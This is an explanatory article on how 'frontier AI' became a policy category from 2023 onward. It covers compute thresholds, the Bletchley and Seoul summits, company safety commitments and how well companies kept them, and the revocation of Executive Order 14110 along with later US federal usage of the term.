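# What happened to "frontier AI" as a policy category after 2024

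## What "frontier AI" meant before the Seoul summit

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and companies took it up in 2023, when the United Kingdom held an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a set of company safety commitments under that name. The US government revoked its main rules for such models in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois later passed laws about them. The term has never had a single definition. Most people who use it have the same few companies in mind, but writing a rule that identifies them has been hard, and the attempts made in 2023 shaped much of what came later.

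### Foundation models and training compute

A foundation model can do many tasks, unlike the many AI systems that do only one, such as recommending videos. Its developer trains it on a large and varied body of text, often with images and computer code, usually to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, and the developer or a customer can adapt it to further tasks. "General-purpose model" means much the same thing in ordinary use.

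Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into an output, over and over as they work through the data. For language models a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

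Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. The developer chooses both quantities before training starts and so knows the approximate total in advance, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to lawmakers.

### The 2023 definition and the figure of 10^26

The phrase "frontier AI" predates the policy category. Brigitte Nerlich searched news and journal databases for *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post from the weeks before the Bletchley summit, and found the first clear uses in 2018, several of them Chinese. In March of that year, for instance, China Daily reported the science minister's plans for "frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" in these examples meant only "cutting-edge".

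*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper of July 2023, linked the term "frontier AI" with danger (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained before the summit that OpenAI had coined the term and that ministers had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked for evidence and pointed out that most of the paper's authors worked elsewhere. Stilgoe was wrong about the coinage,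 judging by Nerlich's findings. His complaint about the agenda is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI also published the paper on its own website.

The word "could" in the definition matters because Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any model of mid-2023 had such abilities. They wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might, because three problems make it risky to wait. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, since particular skills can arrive abruptly even though a model's average error falls smoothly as training grows. Second, safeguards on a released model are unreliable because users find ways around them. Third, models spread. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the model's parameters) on several websites within a week. If this is right, a regulator who first examines a model when it is already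 in use in a hospital or a power station is too late, and should instead be looking at the developer during training. The paper therefore proposed registration, reporting, outside scrutiny and perhaps licences.

Some researchers had called the sudden appearance of new skills a mirage, produced by scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The paper argues that right or wrong is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems fair, but nobody could predict which skill would appear at which scale.

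This made the definition hard to apply, because a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model was likely to be before knowing whether the law covered it. The paper acknowledged that its wording was too imprecise for regulation. It tentatively suggested using training compute instead ("we do not have a definite recommendation"). One simple option was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous.

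Two considerations supported the figure of 10^26. It was perhaps more compute than anyone had yet used to train a model, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. The computing alone would also cost close to $100 million or more at public prices, which kept universities and small firms well below the threshold. The figure was not derived from an assessment of danger. Compute correlates with breadth and depth of ability in general, but nothing in the paper connects 10^26 in particular, as opposed to 10^25 or 10^27, with the ability to help someone make a weapon.

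A fixed compute threshold had known weaknesses. Algorithms become more efficient each year, so increasingly capable models can be trained with less compute than the threshold, a concern that has grown since. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. One suggested remedy was to lower the threshold over time according to benchmark results, much as some statutes adjust sums of money for inflation.

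### The Frontier Model Forum and Bletchley

On 26 July 2023, three weeks after the paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, best practices and information sharing. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large machine-learning models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not require a model to be dangerous.

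Taken literally, this definition excludes every released model, because a model becomes one of the existing models on release. Yet the Forum limited membership to organisations that both develop and deploy frontier models. The founders presumably meant something looser, such as models that are among the most capable. The category already determined who could join a body that hoped to influence regulation. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), a Fortune report from the day of the launch, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby.

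British usage moved the same way within weeks. In April 2023 the government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which by September it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Making Science Public quotes the official explanation, which repeats the danger-based definition almost word for word from a July blog post by Anderljung and two co-authors. By the time of the summit, according to the legal news service Out-Law News, the government was defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of today's most advanced models. The definition no longer mentioned danger, which became a separate topic for discussion about the models it covered. Including models that "match" the most advanced also fixed the oddity in the Forum's definition.

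Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union were represented at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November. Their joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses nearly the same definition but widens it to include "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. A specialised biology model could therefore count as frontier AI under the declaration, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left such models to more targeted rules. The declaration sets no numerical threshold and names nobody to decide which models qualify. It gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but neither provision was enforceable, so a precise definition was hardly needed. The companies that made commitments at Seoul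 six months later had their own definition.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order does not contain the word "frontier". It uses the term "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" usually refers to technology with both civilian and military applications.

To fit the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (from raw data, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform highly at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards. The order's examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological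 or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed much the same tasks three months earlier, plus disinformation, and had used an almost identical phrase about deception. In substance, the American government had adopted the danger-based idea of frontier AI without using the name.

Compute plays no part in that definition. The 10^26 figure comes from a separate provision that required some companies to report to the federal government until the order was revoked in January 2025. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to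 large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The thresholds for models and clusters are roughly consistent, since a cluster running at that full theoretical speed would perform 10^26 operations in between eleven and twelve days. The Federal Register text contains no explanation of why Biden's officials chose these numbers.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the European Union built its AI Act on "general-purpose AI". The Act reserves its heavier duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

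### Three ways to draw the line

The category was meant to single out dangerous models, but nobody could reliably tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. The remaining ways to define the category were relative capability, compute and spending.

The Forum and the Bletchley signatories defined frontier AI by comparing a model with the best existing ones. Applying this definition requires an agreed set of tests, the current leaders' results on them, a rule for how close is close enough, and a way to classify a model that leads in programming but lags in biology. Because the tests need a finished model, a developer cannot be sure before training whether a rule about training will apply. However, the definition does not need revising as the field advances, which suits declarations and research reports. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* still defined frontier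 AI by capability, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". A law with penalties probably needs a firmer definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that some of its authors preferred to cover any development that pushes at the limits of what AI can do, and suggested that this might mean models with more training compute than any already deployed. Applying that test requires knowing how much compute the deployed models took, which companies often do not disclose.

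A fixed compute threshold avoids the comparison. It requires only one number per model, but only the developer is certain to have that number, so the rule must also require developers to keep records or disclose them. It must also specify whether later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) adds to the total, and who is responsible for a model that one firm releases and another trains past the threshold.

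Financial thresholds pick out companies rather than models. Spending on a training run measures nearly the same thing as compute, but the price of a given amount of compute falls as chips get cheaper, and a regulator would need to see the developer's cost accounts. Revenue is simpler because large companies already have audited figures, and the main question is which subsidiaries and affiliates to include. But revenue has little to do with what a model can do, since a rich company may train a weak model and a start-up with a strong one may have sold nothing yet. Anderljung and colleagues treated money only as a side benefit of a compute test, because a developer who can afford so much computing can probably afford to comply. Revenue makes more sense as a second filter to decide which developers of covered models bear the heavier duties, and California used it that way in 2025 with a threshold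 of $500 million.

### An objection to the word

Some critics objected to the word itself, however it was defined. Gina Helfrich titled her 2024 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* "The harms of terminology: Why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'". *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, draws on American history to argue that the idea of the frontier as terrain up for grabs gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation" in land grabs and gold rushes, and could easily do so again with AI.

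The defence is that the word is useful. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares six candidates, including "advanced AI", "general-purpose AI" and "superintelligence", and recommends "frontier AI" where the subject is the most advanced models at a given time. It does not recommend the term for everything, and adds that AI governance should not deal with these models alone. The word's usefulness does not really answer the objection, since a useful word can still have a bad history. Nerlich thought the word's ambiguity probably helped it attract attention, because some people hear innovation in it and others hear a warning.

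## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen companies agreed to the eight commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. They promised to manage severe risks from their frontier models and to explain how in a safety framework published before the next summit, in France. The Bletchley Declaration had only encouraged developers to be open about their plans, without setting a deadline.

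### The definition

The commitments define frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition contains no numbers, such as a compute threshold, benchmark score or sum of money. Its wording is close to Bletchley's, but it drops the specialised models, such as those for biology, that Bletchley included, and adds "systems", which usually means a model together with the software and safeguards around it.

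The rest of the document applies only to frontier AI in this sense, and it gives nobody outside the company the role of deciding which models qualify. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for its new model GPT-4.1. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. That is a defensible reading of the Seoul definition. If the test compares each model with the best in existence, a developer's weaker models can be exempt because of its strongest one, however many people use them.

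### The eight commitments

The document groups its commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks, takes up five of the eight.

Under Commitment I, companies promise to assess risks across a model's life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Anderljung and colleagues had argued in 2023 that scrutiny should begin during training, but the commitment is unconditional only for assessment before deployment.

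Commitment II is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them. These thresholds are based on risk, unlike the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110. Each company sets its own, explains how it chose them and monitors how close its models are to reaching them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives an example from Anthropic in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's threshold is the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what such people could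 achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year.

Commitment III is to state how the company will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft. Commitment IV is to have an explicit process for models that reach a threshold. The company may continue to develop or deploy them only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, but the company itself sets the threshold, assesses the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to carry out these commitments.

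The second outcome is accountability, and under commitment VI companies agree to maintain internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. The third is transparency. Under commitment VII companies publish how they are carrying out the first six, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give governments the details they withhold from the public. Under commitment VIII they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company could apparently comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

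Alongside the numbered list, the companies affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

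### The signatories

Ten of the first sixteen companies were North American. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them from an update to the British government's page.

| Region | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
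| Canada | Cohere | |
| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (both United Arab Emirates) | |
| East Asia | Naver, Samsung Electronics (both South Korea), Zhipu.ai (China) | MiniMax, 01.ai (both China) |

The list of signatories is an imperfect guide to which companies were at the frontier. Companies could sign without having a frontier model, and Nvidia, which did sign, mainly designs chips. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that both later joined a domestic set of commitments, in December 2024, in which 17 Chinese companies pledged to assess the safety of their models before making them public.

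### What the governments promised

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts that governments agreed at Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the first, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals, recognises the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers, and "notes" the companies' commitments, a diplomatic term that stops short of endorsement.

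The leaders annexed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science. In it they supported public AI safety institutes, planned to make their testing methods compatible, and set out to build an international network for the work. This text does not use the word "frontier" at all. (Technology companies also issued a Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May, which is easy to confuse with the safety commitments. The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) is about their role in fostering the AI industry and creating "new added value".)

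The Ministerial Statement of 22 May went furthest. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it, including the United States and India. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration and one of its companies had signed the commitments the day before. The ministers accepted that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries. They also said that models could pose severe risks if they were able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

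The ministers also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without safeguards. In a press release the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement is weaker. It describes an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, and Computer Weekly said it lacked specifics.

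The promise still mattered because shared thresholds would have fixed the main weakness of commitment II. The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. An agreed list of intolerable capabilities would have given them a definite standard to align with and let outsiders compare companies.

No such list seems to have followed. The Paris summit turned to other priorities, and governments were still promising common standards in November 2026. Nine countries signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), including five that had signed the Ministerial Statement in Seoul. In it they cite the Seoul commitments and promise "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", but the declaration contains no thresholds. If the signatories had already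 agreed on some, they would probably have mentioned them there. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold, but it determines which models get extra scrutiny, not how much risk is too much.

### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Five months earlier, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before there was any commitment to do so.

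METR's March 2025 survey gives the clearest count of signatories that had published a policy. It lists twelve of the twenty: the original four plus Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The survey links to each policy and compares their contents under nine headings. xAI had only a draft, and the linked version is dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. The survey does not give a publication date for every policy, so it does not establish which companies met the deadline. METR is also an interested party, having helped Anthropic develop the first such policy.

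Eight signatories were not on the list. METR says in a footnote that two of them, IBM and Samsung, had published "similar documents", but does not explain why these did not count. The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a harder test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced on 19 February. It checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had fulfilled every part of the promise and concluded that ten had not, including Meta, which METR had counted as having a policy. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives the tracker's split as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

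Letter grades involve considerable judgement, but METR's comparison also suggests that some published policies fell short of the commitments. Only nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, and only six had conditions for halting both development and deployment, as commitment IV seems to require.

The signatories that had fallen behind mostly made no progress. Zhang and colleagues still counted twelve published policies in December 2025, and wrote that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had failed to honour the commitment. That judgement is perhaps slightly harsh on IBM and Samsung. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card, that Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Four months later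 Mistral signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions the Seoul commitments favourably.

### Voluntary pledges and later laws

The commitments came with no regulator, penalty or complaints procedure. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them, but said in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that its journalists asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The journalists had reason to ask, because four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, and Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so.

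In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. In August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, Nolan reports. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested the model. The Seoul text doesn't define deployment or set a date for reporting a model's capabilities, so both sides could claim to be right, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute or enforce the commitments.

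Letting companies write their own standards is probably the deeper problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The paper acknowledges that this is a demanding comparison for a young field. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%. The more damaging finding is that the frameworks are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word, which the Seoul text had said should be possible.

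Companies can also rewrite their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. It less clearly allows them to make commitment IV depend on what their competitors do, as some have now done.

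Supporters of the commitments expected them to be useful even without enforcement. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in the British press release that they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Garfinkel's prediction has held up fairly well, since the Midas Project and the sixty lawmakers both judged companies against the commitments. The deadline seems to have had some effect too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, over half of which had announced theirs that year.

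Hendrycks was also right, at least about the form regulation would take. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all call for such frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues write that the companies' policies informed all three. The Seoul commitments were only partly responsible for those policies, since Anthropic's came first and some companies might have followed anyway. But by the time legislators acted, most of the large American developers already had the document the new laws required, which made it difficult to argue that the requirement was impractical.

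California kept the Seoul idea that each company writes its own framework, but went back to a compute threshold of 10^26 operations instead of using the Seoul definition. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

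## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and federal language in 2025

When companies signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul, the United States already required developers of the largest models, under Executive Order 14110, to tell the federal government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. This ended the reporting requirement, but government scientists continued to test models with the companies' cooperation. Six months later, Trump's AI policy repeatedly used the word "frontier", which had never appeared in Biden's order.

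### What developers had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. For most models the interim threshold of 10^26 operations decided who had to report. The text in the Federal Register lists what the government wanted to know:

- any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
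- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, influence "real or virtual events", replicate itself, or help people obtain biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests apparently had no results to report. The reporting provisions did not require a licence or give Commerce the power to stop a training run or a release.

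Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president demand information to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. Commerce officials therefore had to present a rule that was largely about AI safety as a survey of defence suppliers. They argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment increasingly build AI into their products, so the government needs to know which models exist, whether they are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. The argument is plausible, since an unpredictable model could make a weapon less reliable, but it was an indirect way to justify asking whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

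### The proposal for quarterly reports

Commerce met the 90-day deadline with a one-off survey. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys, sent a mandatory questionnaire to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. BIS proposed requiring regular reports in the Federal Register of 11 September 2024.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same would apply to acquiring a large computing cluster. BIS would reply with questions about the subjects in Biden's order and anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company with nothing new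 to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

The proposal would also count multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training, as two operations. A company that counted it as one would get half the total and might wrongly conclude that it was under the threshold. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. BIS would survey models trained mainly on biological sequences separately.

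The draft rule repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its list of dangerous abilities, but the duty to notify BIS applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model met that definition. Only the follow-up questions concerned danger. By September 2024, then, the federal category was in practice a compute threshold. Omaar (2024), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to this use of compute in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

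BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that the paperwork would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS had not issued a final rule by the time Biden left office, and none seems to have followed.

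### Two orders in January 2025

Trump signed two orders that week that are easy to confuse. The first, Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 of Biden's other actions. The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. The preamble attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation was expected, because Trump had promised it during the campaign, as Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) notes.

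Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which replaced Biden's policy with one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the earlier order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of the new policy. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order defines only "artificial intelligence", so it did not replace the old category of powerful models with a new one.

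Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already been revoked for three days when the new order was signed on 23 January, and the text of the new order refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The White House fact sheet for that day nevertheless credits the new order with the revocation.

### What ended and what continued

The effect on each part of the federal scheme depended on its legal basis and on how far the work had got.

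| Measure | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs, weight security and test results | Ended at once |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Stopped before a final version |
| Guidance and studies that agencies had already finished | Remained unless an agency replaced them |
| Memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI | Remained, with revisions due within 60 days of the second order |
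| Agreements for testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Did not depend on the order |
| Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centres | Not on the revocation list |

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit test results and the proposed rulemaking stopped on 20 January. Much of the rest of Biden's order gave agencies one-off tasks, such as writing reports and recommendations, and they had completed many of these. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP that this work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it. The government also still had the answers to the January 2024 survey.

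The revocation also left the underlying legal power in place. Commerce had received its authority under the Defense Production Act from a separate order, 13603, which was not among the 78 revoked. The department therefore no longer had an instruction to question AI developers, but it arguably could still do so.

After the order was revoked, a compute threshold remained in a federal export control for a few months. Biden's officials had issued this control, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it restricted the export of model weights above a compute threshold. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May.

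The testing agreements mattered more. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had reached them with OpenAI and Anthropic under Biden. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they let NIST "receive access to major new models" both before and after public release. This went further than the reporting provisions of Executive Order 14110, which entitled the government to a company's account of its own tests but not to the model. In other respects the agreements were much weaker. They were voluntary and covered only two companies, and the Research Service notes that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests. They also did not replace the reports on weight security and computing clusters, or the advance notice of large training runs.

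### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an unfair description of the institute, whose job was to produce voluntary guidelines and best practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

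The tasks listed in the same announcement depart less from past policy than Lutnick's remarks do. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's order named much the same dangers in its definition of dual-use foundation models. The order's other example, a model that evades human control through deception, is not on Lutnick's list, although "such as" leaves room for it.

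Limiting CAISI to "demonstrable" risks could forbid it to act on the precautionary reasoning in Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 white paper. The word might also just mean that CAISI should study risks it can test, which is sensible advice for an evaluation team. The announcement does not make clear which reading is right.

The announcement gave some tasks new emphasis. CAISI would assess foreign AI systems for "backdoors" and malign influence, and it would represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The announcement usually calls the models "commercial AI systems". It never uses the word "frontier", and "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

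Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, saw a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao is more convincing on the centre's purpose, since defending American firms against foreign regulators is an odd task for a safety institute. Later events support MacKenzie on testing. By June 2026 Google, xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models to CAISI for security testing, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

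The Congressional Research Service describes the wider trend as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The vocabulary did change in this way, but the two periods were less different than this description suggests. The reporting duties Biden imposed rested on a national defence statute and dealt largely with weapons, hacking and theft.

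### "Frontier" in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. Two of its section headings contain the word "frontier", but the sections cover quite different subjects.

One section, "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", recommends that the government buy only from "frontier large language model (LLM) developers" whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It also recommends that CAISI study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Both recommendations concern the content of popular chatbots' answers. A model could be biased or censored without being able to help anyone build a weapon, so this use of "frontier" has little to do with the severe risks described in the 2023 white paper.

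The section under the other heading, on putting the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", is much closer to the 2023 idea. It says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and calls for CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate them. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, mentions new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction among the feared risks. Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, put this section first among the plan's promising recommendations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

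The plan also directs intelligence agencies and others to gather information on "foreign frontier AI projects", and a passage in AGORA's copy describes the inner workings of "frontier AI systems" as "poorly understood". Trump's epigraph uses "frontier" in its older sense, in the phrase "a new frontier of scientific discovery".

None of these passages includes a compute threshold or a test for which models count as "frontier". The omission hardly matters for most of them, since an intelligence agency, for example, can study a foreign laboratory without a legal definition. It matters more for the procurement recommendation, because a developer might lose federal contracts under it and would want to know whether the recommendation applied.

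The revocation therefore ended the only general federal reporting duty tied to a threshold, but it did not abolish "frontier AI" as a federal category. Biden's legal category had a different name, and Trump's officials used "frontier" more freely than Biden's order had. They also continued to evaluate much the same dangers. In 2024 a company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about it. A year later the same company could be a "frontier developer" in the Action Plan and owe the government no report under either of Trump's January orders.

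### The administration's reasons and its critics

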